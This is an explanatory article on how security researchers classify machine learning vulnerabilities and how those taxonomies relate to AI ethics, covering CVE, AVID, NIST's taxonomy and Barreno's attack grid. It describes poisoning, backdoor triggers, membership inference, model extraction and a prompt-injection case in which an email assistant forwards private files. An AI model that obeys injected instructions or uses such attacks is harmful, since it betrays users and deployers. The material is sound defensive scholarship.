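# Taxonomies of machine learning vulnerabilities and their relation to AI ethics

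## What is a machine learning vulnerability, and what does AI ethics cover?

A machine learning vulnerability is, loosely, a weakness in a machine learning system that someone can exploit to cause a bad effect. Security researchers sort these weaknesses, and the attacks that use them, into taxonomies, which are classifications with stated rules for what belongs in each category. With a taxonomy, two people can tell when they have found the same flaw, and a developer can look up what others did about it. AI ethics is a related field that starts from the harm AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. How much the two fields overlap depends a good deal on what counts as a vulnerability, which specialists have not agreed on.

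### How machine learning systems work and how people attack them

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The result is a model, a large set of numbers used to compute an output from an input. During training, an algorithm adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data. People then use the finished model on new inputs, a stage called deployment.

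*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also divides systems into predictive and generative AI. A predictive system assigns a label or a number to its input, such as "spam" to an email or a 4% chance of default to a loan applicant. A generative system produces new content, such as text or images. Chatbots are generative, and so are most of today's agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps.

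Computer security traditionally protects confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) and availability (access). Machine learning systems can lose any of the three. A medical model loses confidentiality if an outsider can recover a patient's record from it. A self-driving car loses integrity if someone alters a stop sign so that the car's model classifies it as a speed limit sign. An online service loses availability if an attacker sends it inputs that use so much computing time that other customers get no answer. Vassilev and colleagues use the heading "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because researchers in this area use "privacy" for both leaks of personal data and theft of the model itself.

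A few attack names recur in the literature. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input, such as an altered stop sign, is called an adversarial example. Poisoning means tampering with the training data or the model itself so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. In a privacy attack, someone typically queries a deployed model to learn about its training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. In model extraction, the attacker tries to learn the model's design or parameters, which are often trade secrets. Prompt injection affects systems that run on language models. The attacker inserts instructions that override those of the developer or user, either by typing them or by hiding them in a web page or document that the system will process.

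### From weakness to harm

In security, "weakness", "vulnerability", "exploit", "incident" and "harm" have distinct meanings, though people outside the field tend to use them almost interchangeably. Suppose a web shop's software inserts whatever a visitor types in the search box directly into a database command. That flaw is a weakness, which MITRE's *About CWE* defines as a condition in a component that could, in some circumstances, help to introduce vulnerabilities. The vulnerability is the particular instance of the weakness in this shop's software. An exploit is the means of using the vulnerability, here a line of text that makes the database return the whole customer list. If a thief enters that line and downloads the list, that is an incident. The harm is what then happens to the customers, who may lose money or have their home addresses exposed.

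Vulnerabilities often don't lead to harm. The engineers' association IEEE points out that a vulnerability is harmless on its own, since somebody must have both a way to reach it and the ability to exploit it. *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, by Tuovinen and Halunen, applies this point to road signs. In 2018, researchers altered signs so that people could still read them but the models that classify them were confused. The experiment established a vulnerability and a working exploit, but no driver was hurt. Tuovinen and Halunen complain that press coverage of such findings tends to focus on the worst case.

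### CVE, CWE and CVSS

Three linked systems track vulnerabilities in ordinary software. One of them, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 CVEs for 2025 and cites a forecast of about 70,000 for 2026.

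Authorised organisations assign CVE numbers, and many of them make the affected products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the maker usually gets to decide first whether a reported flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the maker either declines to give it a number or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides instead.

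Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a list of types of weakness. The web shop's mistake, SQL injection, is a long-known type listed as CWE-89. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE entry identifies a type, while a specific vulnerability in a specific product receives a CVE number. The CVE rules recommend that each CVE record also state the CWE type.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and in its current versions a score of 9.0 or more is "critical". NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a guide from the US National Vulnerability Database, warns that the score is not a measure of risk. The database rates only a flaw's innate characteristics, so a flaw rated 9.8 in a program that hardly anyone runs may matter less than one rated 6 in a program that every hospital runs. If a vendor gives no details, the database's staff assume the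 worst and enter a 10. CVE numbers do not rank flaws. Speakers at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) stressed that CVE is a naming system, and that a record does not show which flaws an organisation should fix first.

### Three definitions of an AI vulnerability

These systems were developed around conventional software, and their underlying definition of a vulnerability does not fit AI easily. The first part of the CVE definition covers one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker could use to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second part covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a definition from a long-standing American coordination centre for software flaws, has nearly the same wording as this second part.

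Under the rules, a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and a product's use of AI cannot by itself determine whether a condition counts. Changes in society can create new vulnerabilities. The example in the rules is changing attitudes to sending data unencrypted.

Official definitions of "vulnerability" vary. NIST's glossary of computer security terms lists several. One requires a possible failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Another is much broader and covers any software mistake that leads to unintended behaviour.

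The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a non-profit catalogue, uses an even broader definition. It defines a vulnerability as "a high-level evidence of an AI failure mode". A failure mode is a way in which a system goes wrong, with or without an attacker. AVID calls a single documented example of the failure a "report". It presents this as in line with CVE, but its definition doesn't mention an exploitable weakness or damage to security. The definition is deliberately broad because AVID intends to record unintentional failures as well as attacks.

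*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an outcome-based view, in which the mechanism of a failure matters less than whether it violates a security property. If a command makes a system leak sensitive data, the system has a vulnerability, whether it is a database or a language model. The opposing view is that AI flaws are special because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data and abilities that traditional security never had to consider. As stated, the outcome-based view is close to the CVE definition, but it is less strict about where in the system the weakness sits, which has become a point of dispute for AI.

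### A leaked record, a biased loan model and an invented fact

All three definitions seem to cover a model trained on hospital files that reveals a patient's record when a stranger asks the right questions. The record is no longer secret, someone can cause this deliberately, and giving out patients' records is clearly a way for a model to go wrong.

People disagree about which part of a machine learning system to call vulnerable. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model that leaks its training data is behaving as expected, and that the fault lies with the surrounding application for failing to control or monitor queries. On this view, a CVE number for the model would only restate that models in general are open to such attacks. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for deliberately poisoned models. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* report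 that an AI working group within CVE takes a similar view, that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves.

This is a reasonable argument about who should fix the leak, but a much weaker one for saying there is no vulnerability. NVIDIA's summary of CVE policy leaves out the half about security policies, and a hospital's duty to keep records secret is surely a policy of that kind. Companies that address attacks of this sort are fairly willing to accept reports of them. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found five mentions of inference attacks, which extract information about training data. The attacks were eligible for reporting in four of the five. A vulnerability may still not get a CVE number. If the hospital built the model for itself and never released it, the CVE rules advise against assigning one.

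The definitions differ more over the biased loan model. Suppose a bank's model rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than those from other groups because it learned from decades of skewed lending decisions. Even if its outputs are incorrect, this is not an integrity violation as Vassilev and colleagues define it, because nobody deliberately interfered with the system. NVIDIA lists bias among the statistical behaviours that fall outside the CVE definition. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, agree that many serious reports of bias may not fit that definition, so they propose adding a wider term, "flaw", for unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope.

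The loan model clearly qualifies under AVID's definition. AVID's example of a vulnerability is gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, with two reports that measure the bias in separate contexts using different metrics and datasets. The outcome-based view excludes the loan model unless one adds fairness to the list of security properties.

If an attacker had poisoned the bank's training data and the model turned down exactly the same people, the effect on those applicants would be the same. But integrity would have failed through deliberate interference, so the outcome-based view would now cover the case, and the CVE definition very probably would too.

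A chatbot that invents facts, or "hallucinates", is the hardest of the three to place. OpenAI (2025) assigns the CVE numbers for its own products and reserves them for technical flaws that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. It sends hallucinations to a separate channel for safety reports, along with jailbreaks (prompts that make a model produce output its developer has tried to prevent). Other companies mostly do the same. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, hallucination came up seven times and was eligible only once. Amazon said it excluded such issues because they had no clear impact on application security.

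Another reason for caution, from Cattell and colleagues, is that everyone expects machine learning models to make some mistakes. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report describing an easy, repeatable way around the filter may force the developer to change how the system works. Similarly, one invented court case from a chatbot is an expected error, if an embarrassing one. Hidden text that reliably makes the chatbot give false answers to other people is an attack on integrity, and would count as a vulnerability under the outcome-based view.

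AVID's definition covers both kinds of invention, since both are failure modes. Tuovinen and Halunen think this definition is too broad. They object to an AVID entry about ChatGPT failing to obey word constraints in a prompt, which they consider only tenuously related to security. Yet they concede that almost any failure might be exploitable in some setting, because a general-purpose system has so many uses. Whether a failure is a vulnerability would then depend on the context of use, and a catalogue that records only the model and its behaviour will often lack the information needed to decide.

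AVID has since decided to add no new "vulnerabilities" for the time being and to file every submission as a report. In *What's New in AVID*, which announces the database's 2026 rebuild, Majumdar explains that the community has no broadly agreed definition of an AI vulnerability.

### What AI ethics is concerned with

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use AI systems, and of how those systems affect people. Much of its practical output is guidelines. Tuovinen and Halunen draw on a review of 84 such documents that identified eleven principles. Transparency appears most often, followed by justice and fairness, then non-maleficence, the avoidance of harm. The rest are responsibility, privacy, beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, dignity, sustainability and solidarity. People who work in AI ethics use these principles to ask whom a system harms and who is answerable for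 it, whether or not anyone attacked it. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST leaves out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without adversarial use. A loan model that is unfair by accident is therefore a central case for AI ethics but falls outside the NIST taxonomy.

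## How do researchers build a taxonomy of attacks and vulnerabilities?

Researchers start a taxonomy by choosing what to classify. NIST chose attacks, so its taxonomy excludes the accidentally unfair loan model, which a different choice would have included. Researchers then pick the dimensions along which the items can differ, gather cases, sort them and test whether the categories work. In practice these steps overlap, since a case that fits nowhere usually forces a change to the dimensions.

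### Choosing what to classify

The unit of a taxonomy is the kind of thing it sorts, which for machine learning is usually attacks, weaknesses, failure modes or harms. Suppose someone slips false records into a hospital's training data, and the resulting model recommends the wrong dose of a drug. A taxonomy of attacks would class this as poisoning, and a taxonomy of weaknesses would put it under failures to check where data came from. A taxonomy of failure modes would group it with other wrong outputs, including wrong doses that no attacker caused, and a taxonomy of harms would put it under injury to patients.

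In *Odyssey*, a MITRE report on machine learning security, Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021) start from the consequences of attacks. They do so because software weaknesses vary widely, but the consequences of exploiting them fall into a few categories, which are the same whether or not a system uses machine learning. They take consequences that CWE already lists, such as "modify data" and "read data", group them under integrity, availability and confidentiality, and then identify the attacks that produce them. A designer who knows which consequences would be serious for a given system can then look up the relevant attacks without being a specialist.

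In *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023) start from assets, following the ISO 27000 family of security standards. They list everything worth protecting over a system's life, from data sources to the running system. For each asset, they identify who supplies or handles it and could therefore attack it, the threats it faces, its weaknesses, and the measures that protect it. They also use the list to find gaps in research, and mark the protective measures that have not been studied enough.

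The standards define an asset as anything that has value to the organisation, which can leave out the people its systems harm. For example, a taxonomy built on assets would include a bank's loan model but tend to miss what happens to the applicants it wrongly rejects, unless the bank counts fair treatment among the things it protects.

Researchers can easily mix different kinds of category in one taxonomy without noticing. Piao and colleagues sorted 140 mentions of AI vulnerabilities in vendors' policies into three groups. Vendors described 23% of the vulnerabilities by the security goal that fails, such as control over who can read data, and 41% by the method of attack, such as prompt injection or model extraction. The remaining 36% concerned what a generative system produces, such as harmful output. These groups are a fair description of how vendors write, but they would make poor rules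 for sorting vulnerabilities because they overlap. For example, an attack that uses prompt injection to read another customer's files would fit the first two groups equally well.

### Trees and grids

A dimension is a question about every attack or vulnerability, such as when the attacker intervenes or what damage follows. Researchers can arrange the answers as a tree, where each item belongs to one category at each level and the categories get narrower, or as a grid, where each item gets a value on every dimension independently.

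Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted every vulnerability to have a unique place in a taxonomy, much as biologists can identify an animal by its path from kingdom down to genus. Developers could then count the known flaws in each branch to see where to concentrate their efforts.

The drawback of a tree is that one question has to come first. If the first split is between attacks during training and attacks after deployment, two attacks that do the same damage can end up on different main branches. For example, an attacker can extract sensitive training data by querying a finished model, or can poison the data beforehand so that the model leaks information. Splitting by damage first would group these leaks together, but it would also spread poisoning attacks across several branches. Kawamoto and colleagues' classification of damage lists data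 poisoning under malfunction, exhaustion of computing resources and leakage of training data. A grid avoids this problem because a reader can look up either all the leaks or all the poisoning attacks.

However, a grid grows quickly as dimensions are added. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, describe an attack on a computer network as a chain of five parts. The attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, then performs an action on a target to get an unauthorised result. They list 8 kinds of tool, 3 of vulnerability, 11 actions, 7 targets and 5 results, which multiply to 9,240 combinations. Many of these make no sense. For example, one can log in to an account or a program, but not to a piece of data. An analyst doesn't have to memorise the combinations, only the 34 entries that make them up.

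Some taxonomies combine dimensions with trees. Howard and Longstaff describe an earlier taxonomy of security flaws by Landwehr and colleagues, which has three dimensions: how a flaw got into a program, when in the life cycle it got in, and where in the software or hardware it sits. The first dimension is a tree that separates intentional from inadvertent flaws, then splits the intentional ones into malicious and non-malicious, and so on down to types such as the Trojan horse.

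### Categories from principles and categories from cases

Researchers can deduce categories from general principles, for example by reasoning that any attack must damage secrecy, correctness or access. Or they can collect real cases and group similar ones.

Neumann and Parker, whose work Howard and Longstaff review, used actual occurrences to list eight types of computer abuse, from glancing at someone's terminal to intentionally bad administration. The security writer Amoroso found the eight types less intuitive and harder to remember than three simple threats, but admitted that a list based on actual occurrences was hard to dispute. Howard and Longstaff think a careful list of this kind could sort real attacks cleanly, but they doubt that many people would adopt one, since no structure connects the categories.

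Categories deduced from principles are easier to remember and can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, but the principles may be incomplete or too general to help. Winder and colleagues started from an earlier NIST taxonomy that divided attacks into poisoning, evasion and "oracle" attacks, in which someone queries a model to extract hidden information. They had to add tampering with a model while it runs, and also the sponge attack, which works because inputs of equal size can take very different amounts of time or energy to process. Availability had been a principle of computer security for decades, but that principle alone was not enough to predict such inputs.

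Howard and Longstaff derived their scheme mainly from theory, then refined it with their experience of classifying incidents reported to CERT/CC between 1989 and 1997. This order seems sensible for a scheme that other people will use, because researchers can start with categories drawn from theory and correct them where they don't fit real incidents.

### Tests of a good taxonomy

Howard and Longstaff give six tests for the categories, which they take from Amoroso:

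- They are mutually exclusive, so an item in one category cannot also belong in another.
- They are exhaustive, so every possible item has a place.
- They are unambiguous, with definitions precise enough to leave no doubt about where an item goes.
- They are repeatable, so that different people, or the same person on another day, get the same result.
- They are logical and intuitive enough for people to accept them.
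- They are useful for understanding the field.

Plain lists of attack names make poor taxonomies because their entries can overlap. One list that Howard and Longstaff examine has 24 entries, including viruses and logic bombs (hidden code that runs under set conditions), but a virus may contain a logic bomb. A longer list, such as the 96-term one they also mention, doesn't help. Another scheme has only three categories: corruption, leakage and denial of service. Most attacks fit just one category, but knowing that an attack counts as "leakage" only helps someone prevent it to a limited extent.

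A builder can also make a taxonomy pass the test of exhaustiveness just by adding a category called "other", which guarantees that everything has a place. Landwehr and colleagues' scheme has several such categories, and Howard and Longstaff take them as a sign that the list may not be exhaustive.

Repeatability is the easiest of the six to measure. Two people sort the same items separately, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with chance. If *p* is the share of items on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Two people who agree on 90% of items when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

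Piao and colleagues ran this check on the scheme they used to code vendors' policies. Two of them independently coded 100 of the 422 passages, and their agreement was high (kappa = 0.816). But they had developed the categories together, so they probably shared assumptions that were missing from the written definitions. Howard and Longstaff's test is stricter because it requires the same result regardless of who does the sorting.

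No taxonomy is likely to pass all six tests. Howard and Longstaff say their own is unlikely to, because any taxonomy is an approximation and the available information about security incidents is often imprecise.

### Flaws that appear at several levels

When researchers classify vulnerabilities, the hardest requirement to meet is that categories be mutually exclusive. Bishop and Bailey tried to classify two security flaws under three existing schemes (PA, RISOS and Aslam's), and under each scheme they could classify the flaws in more than one way.

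Classifying a flaw is difficult partly because the same flaw can exist at several levels of a system at once. For example, a flaw in a web shop's search box might let a thief download the customer list. Someone looking at the web page would call the flaw a missing check on what visitors type. A database specialist would say that the program mixes a visitor's text with its own commands. An administrator might say that the search box shouldn't use an account that can read the whole customer list. All three are right, so if the taxonomy has a category for each, the flaw's classification depends on which level the analyst examines.

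Machine learning adds more levels at which a vulnerability can be classified. Suppose an email assistant opens a message with hidden instructions and forwards private files to a stranger. The model failed to separate instructions from content, but the application also let it send mail without asking, and the company gave it access to every file. NVIDIA's argument that CVE numbers belong to applications and not to models is in effect about which level a vulnerability should be assigned to. If a taxonomy treats "model flaw" and "application flaw" as exclusive categories, researchers have to choose one even though the choice can't be settled on technical grounds, and their choice can determine who is expected to fix the problem.

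Categories based on the stages of a system's life can overlap in the same way. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a model misbehave when its input contains an attacker's chosen trigger. Kawamoto and colleagues point out that a backdoor attack requires malicious action both during development and during operation, so it belongs to both categories in a taxonomy that separates training attacks from deployment attacks.

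One remedy is to classify smaller pieces. Howard and Longstaff distinguish attacks from incidents, so when an intruder uses several methods, an analyst can classify each attack separately and record them together as one incident. Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, breaks each vulnerability into small parts that he calls "primitive conditions". For the web shop, these might include the unchecked text and the account with too many privileges. He hypothesizes that preventing these conditions will prevent vulnerabilities, including ones that nobody has discovered. An analyst who uses this approach can describe the flaw as a combination of conditions and doesn't have to choose between the web page and the database as its location.

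Another remedy is to allow double entries and state a rule for doubtful cases. Piao and colleagues did this when they matched vendors' vulnerability types to a list of AI risks from MIT. In ambiguous cases they favoured the most direct and demonstrable threat, but they let some types have two matches. Data leakage, for instance, counts as both a security vulnerability and a loss of privacy. Both labels probably fit, but adding up the categories then counts some items twice.

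### Barreno and colleagues' eight cells

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presented an influential early taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, developed at Berkeley. It classifies attacks by three properties, each with two possible values, using the example of an intrusion detection system, a program that labels network traffic as normal or hostile.

Influence is what the attacker can affect. A causative attack changes the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack probes or exploits the model without altering its training. Specificity is how narrow the attacker's aim is. A targeted attack concentrates on one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attacker accepts any error of a very general kind. Barreno and colleagues treat specificity as a continuous scale between the two.

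The third choice, security violation, uses "integrity" and "availability" in a narrow sense. An integrity attack makes the system accept something hostile as normal, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes effectively unusable. These errors are usually false positives, in which the system blocks something harmless.

Two options on each of three dimensions make eight cells. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, later filled them with attacks on a spam filter:

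| Influence and specificity | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mistrain the filter to let one particular spam message through | Mistrain the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mistrain the filter to let any of several spam messages through | Mistrain the filter to block normal email broadly |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one particular inbox |
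| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam message | Flood any of several inboxes |

A poisoned spam filter belongs in the top half of the table because poisoning is causative. The other two choices depend on the attacker's goal. Suppose a spammer plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot distinguish the two. If it retrains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it will let the advertisement through. This is a causative integrity attack, and it is targeted if the spammer only wants to send that one message. It works only if the filter retrains before the spam campaign begins, and it is harder with words that strongly suggest spam, such as "Viagra".

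The attacker may instead want the filter to block good mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that someone who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make a real filter, SpamBayes, useless. Huang, Joseph and colleagues describe how such an attack can work in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). The attacker sends spam containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words, and once the filter has trained on it, those words count as signs of spam. Users who keep losing legitimate mail will probably switch the filter off and then see the advertisements. This is a causative, indiscriminate availability attack. It becomes targeted if, for example, a dishonest merchant uses only the words likely to appear in a customer's order to a competitor.

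Huang and colleagues note that spammers' known attacks on working filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, in which they disguised their messages. The taxonomy's grid also included causative attacks, and this helped to motivate the Berkeley group to study them. A list of observed cases could hardly have done this, because it doesn't show which kinds of attack are missing.

The dimensions also have a mathematical basis. Huang and colleagues describe an attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*. The attacker chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data the model will later classify. The algorithm learns a model *f* from the training data, and the players compare its prediction *f*(*x*) with the true label *y* for each new input *x*. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not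 corrupt the training data, so *f* is the same as it would be without an attacker. The influence dimension therefore determines which procedures the attacker can use. The other two dimensions determine which errors benefit the attacker, and on how many inputs.

None of the scheme's eight original cells covered stealing information. Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of security violation, covering attacks that use a model's responses to infer confidential data. This increased the number of cells to twelve.

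More fundamentally, the 2010 version assumes a system with two possible outputs, harmful and harmless, and leaves more complicated outputs for future work. A chatbot's essay is neither a false positive nor a false negative, so researchers would have to redefine the third dimension before they could place a jailbreak in the grid.

Later authors also redefined "integrity" and "availability". Winder and colleagues count any attack that undermines a model's inferences as an integrity violation, and reserve availability for attacks that make a model run too slowly or not at all. So they would class an attack that trains a spam filter to block legitimate mail as an integrity violation, whereas Barreno and colleagues class it as an availability violation. Attack totals from different taxonomies may therefore not be comparable, even when the category names match.

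### A taxonomy made from other taxonomies

By the 2020s, researchers had enough classifications of attacks on AI to build new ones by merging them. Piao and colleagues built what they called a meta-taxonomy this way, to compare academic research with vendors' policies.

The researchers searched academic databases for surveys and taxonomies of AI attacks published after 2020 and found 458 articles. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept 146 candidates. To qualify, a paper had to be full-length, focus on attacks rather than defences, cover more than one narrow topic and offer a high-level classification of its own. One of the three researchers read the papers in full and collected their categories, stopping when two papers after the first 11 added nothing new. All three then reviewed the scheme together.

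Next they checked the scheme against AI papers from four leading security conferences held between 2020 and 2024. They started with 359 papers, excluded those on topics such as using AI to detect attacks, and searched the remaining 260 for types of vulnerability that the surveys had missed. The finished scheme has six categories, which they list in a supplementary file. In the paper itself, they discuss topics including adversarial attacks, instruction tuning, and model extraction and inversion (inversion means reconstructing training data from a model).

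Stopping when new material adds nothing is a common and reasonable rule, but two papers in a row is a small number. Surveys also borrow categories from one another, so new ones may stop appearing before the list is complete. The check against conference papers is a better safeguard because those papers report technical work directly. However, more than 64% of them covered adversarial attacks and instruction tuning, and another quarter covered model extraction and inversion. The remaining tenth or so provides little evidence for judging whether the rarer categories are right.

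Piao and colleagues report a kappa for the separate scheme they applied to vendors' policies but not for the meta-taxonomy, so it is unclear how consistently outsiders would apply its six categories.

### What each source of evidence tends to miss

The choice of cases affects a taxonomy as much as the choice of dimensions. Academic papers are convenient sources because they describe their attacks in detail, but researchers are rewarded for technical novelty, so a crude attack that works every day may not get published. The field the papers come from also matters. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured technical problems by sampling security conferences. They could instead have drawn on research about how AI enables discrimination, how people perceive unfairness, or psychological harm. A taxonomy built from that research would have been far more likely to include a loan model that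 is biased by accident.

Incident databases have nearly the reverse problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies heavily on news reports and submissions from the public. Misinformation is easy to spot because its makers want people to see it, but a model theft may never become news because the company quietly fixes the flaw or nobody detects the thief. In Piao and colleagues' data, adversarial examples, poisoning and model extraction together accounted for over half of the research papers, while the categories for model theft and adversarial examples accounted for less than 10% of reported incidents, though neither figure measures how often such attacks happen.

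Interviews and consultations, such as the one Microsoft held for its 2019 list of failure modes, can reveal near misses that were never published. But people can only describe what they have noticed, and a company's staff may be reluctant to discuss failures that could lead to a lawsuit. The results also depend on who is consulted. Engineers at a bank will know about odd inputs and broken data feeds. A rejected applicant may know something about the model that the engineers don't, but probably can't say what went wrong inside it.

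In threat modelling, analysts work out who might attack a system, what those people want and what they are able to do. This can reveal attacks before anyone attempts them. It can also fill a taxonomy with attacks that no one would bother to carry out, since security researchers generally prefer to overestimate an attacker's abilities, as Barreno and colleagues say they do. The taxonomy will also omit goals the analysts didn't think of, as happened with privacy in 2006, and accidents, which have no attacker to model.

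Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone else does. It produces working demonstrations, but only of attacks the testers can carry out in the time they have. Huang and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" attack on a program that detects abnormal network traffic. The attacker adds junk traffic to the training data and increases the amount slightly each week, by 1% in the slowest version. Slower versions were harder to notice but took many weeks to blind the detector, so a two-week exercise would be unlikely to find them.

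Another reason bias in lending is hard for a red team to detect is that no single rejection proves it. The testers would have to compare outcomes across many applicants, which is closer to an audit than to an attack. Combining red teaming with threat modelling and the security literature would not help much, because all three usually start from an imagined adversary.

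## Which categories does the security literature use?

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Security staff also use MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attackers' methods; the OWASP Top 10 lists, which rank risks; and CWE, which lists types of software mistake. The four overlap a good deal, but each sorts a different kind of thing, so an attack that clearly fits one category in one list can fit several in another, or none.

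### NIST's five dimensions

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, in March 2025. In December 2026, the taxonomy's web page showed no later edition, only a notice of an error on page x, where the index of attacks begins.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a fraudster might slip false records into a bank's training data so that its loan model will approve his application. This attack targets a predictive system during training, although the bank only suffers from it after deployment. His goal is an integrity violation, because he wants the model to give an output he has chosen. The capability he needs is control over some of the training data.

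An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. Researchers make this very strong assumption to test a defence against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks the most practical because they need only the access ordinary users have. Anything in between is grey-box. The fraudster is probably a grey-box attacker, who has some idea of what the bank's records look like but doesn't know how the model uses them.

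The NIST index groups attacks by type of system and then mostly by goal, and gives each kind of attack a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. A reader looking for every attack that needs only query access has to check the diagrams or the text instead.

### Attacks on predictive systems

An availability attack prevents other people or programs from getting timely, reliable access to a system. One version, the energy-latency attack, wastes time or energy, as the sponge attack does. Poisoning can also count as an availability attack if it makes the model too inaccurate to be useful. Vassilev and colleagues agree with Barreno and colleagues on this point, but Winder and colleagues disagree.

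An integrity attack makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. Evasion does this after deployment, and poisoning does it during training. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen inputs, such as the fraudster's application. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to a trigger, which might be an unusual job title that gets a loan for anyone who puts it on the form. Backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control over both the training data and the later input.

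In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself rather than the data. This can happen in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together and each sends updates to a central server. A dishonest participant can send harmful updates, but making the shared model inaccurate overall usually takes a large share of the participants.

There are four main kinds of privacy attack on predictive systems. One is model extraction, and the other three target the training data:

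- Data reconstruction recovers the content of individual records.
- Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Property inference reveals something about the training data as a whole, such as the fraction of people in it with a sensitive characteristic.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained its model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns the diagnosis. A widely used method relies on the model's loss, which measures how far an output is from the right answer. Training reduces the loss on the training records, so it tends to be lower for records the model has seen. The attacker guesses that the neighbour's record *x* was included if its loss, *L*(*x*), is lower than *T*, the average loss on the training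 records. Other researchers train thousands of imitation models to learn how a model treats records it has seen. This takes far more computation, but Vassilev and colleagues report that the two methods are similarly precise when false alarms have to be rare.

Model extraction is often a step towards another attack, because someone who has worked out a model's design and parameters can then use white-box methods against it. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, an exact copy is impossible, so attackers aim for a model that performs about as well at the same task.

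### "Privacy" instead of "confidentiality"

All four of these attacks come under "privacy" because the field uses the word for both leaks and theft. The term also avoids confusion with keeping data confidential during training. A developer can do that with cryptography and still end up with a model that reveals the data to people who query it. Vassilev and colleagues are concerned with this later leak.

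The drawback is that the heading combines two kinds of victim. When someone reconstructs a medical record, a patient loses privacy in the everyday sense, but when someone extracts a model, a company loses a trade secret. A count of "privacy compromises" could therefore consist entirely of stolen trade secrets. The two also need different defences. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a model's output, protects the patient against reconstruction and membership inference but doesn't protect the company against model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote, where they say that a stolen model may also lead to privacy violations for individuals, such as identity theft.

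### The six capabilities

For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- Training data control: the attacker can add or change some of the training examples.
- Model control: the attacker can change the model's parameters, for instance through malicious updates in federated learning.
- Testing data control: the attacker can alter the inputs that the deployed model receives, as in evasion.
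- Label limit: the attacker cannot choose the labels on the poisoned examples.
- Source code control: the attacker can change the code of the learning algorithm or of a library it uses, which is often open source.
- Query access: the attacker can send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

Label limit is on the list, though it is a restriction rather than a capability, because it distinguishes ordinary data poisoning from clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker cannot use false labels. A bank that checks its training data for wrong labels might catch ordinary poisoning but would probably miss clean-label poisoning.

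An attacker's capabilities are perhaps the most useful dimension for a defender, who can often limit them but can't change the attacker's goals. A hospital that trains its model only on its own verified records is less vulnerable to data poisoning. If it lets the public query the model, it still has to consider membership inference and energy-latency attacks.

### Why accidents are missing

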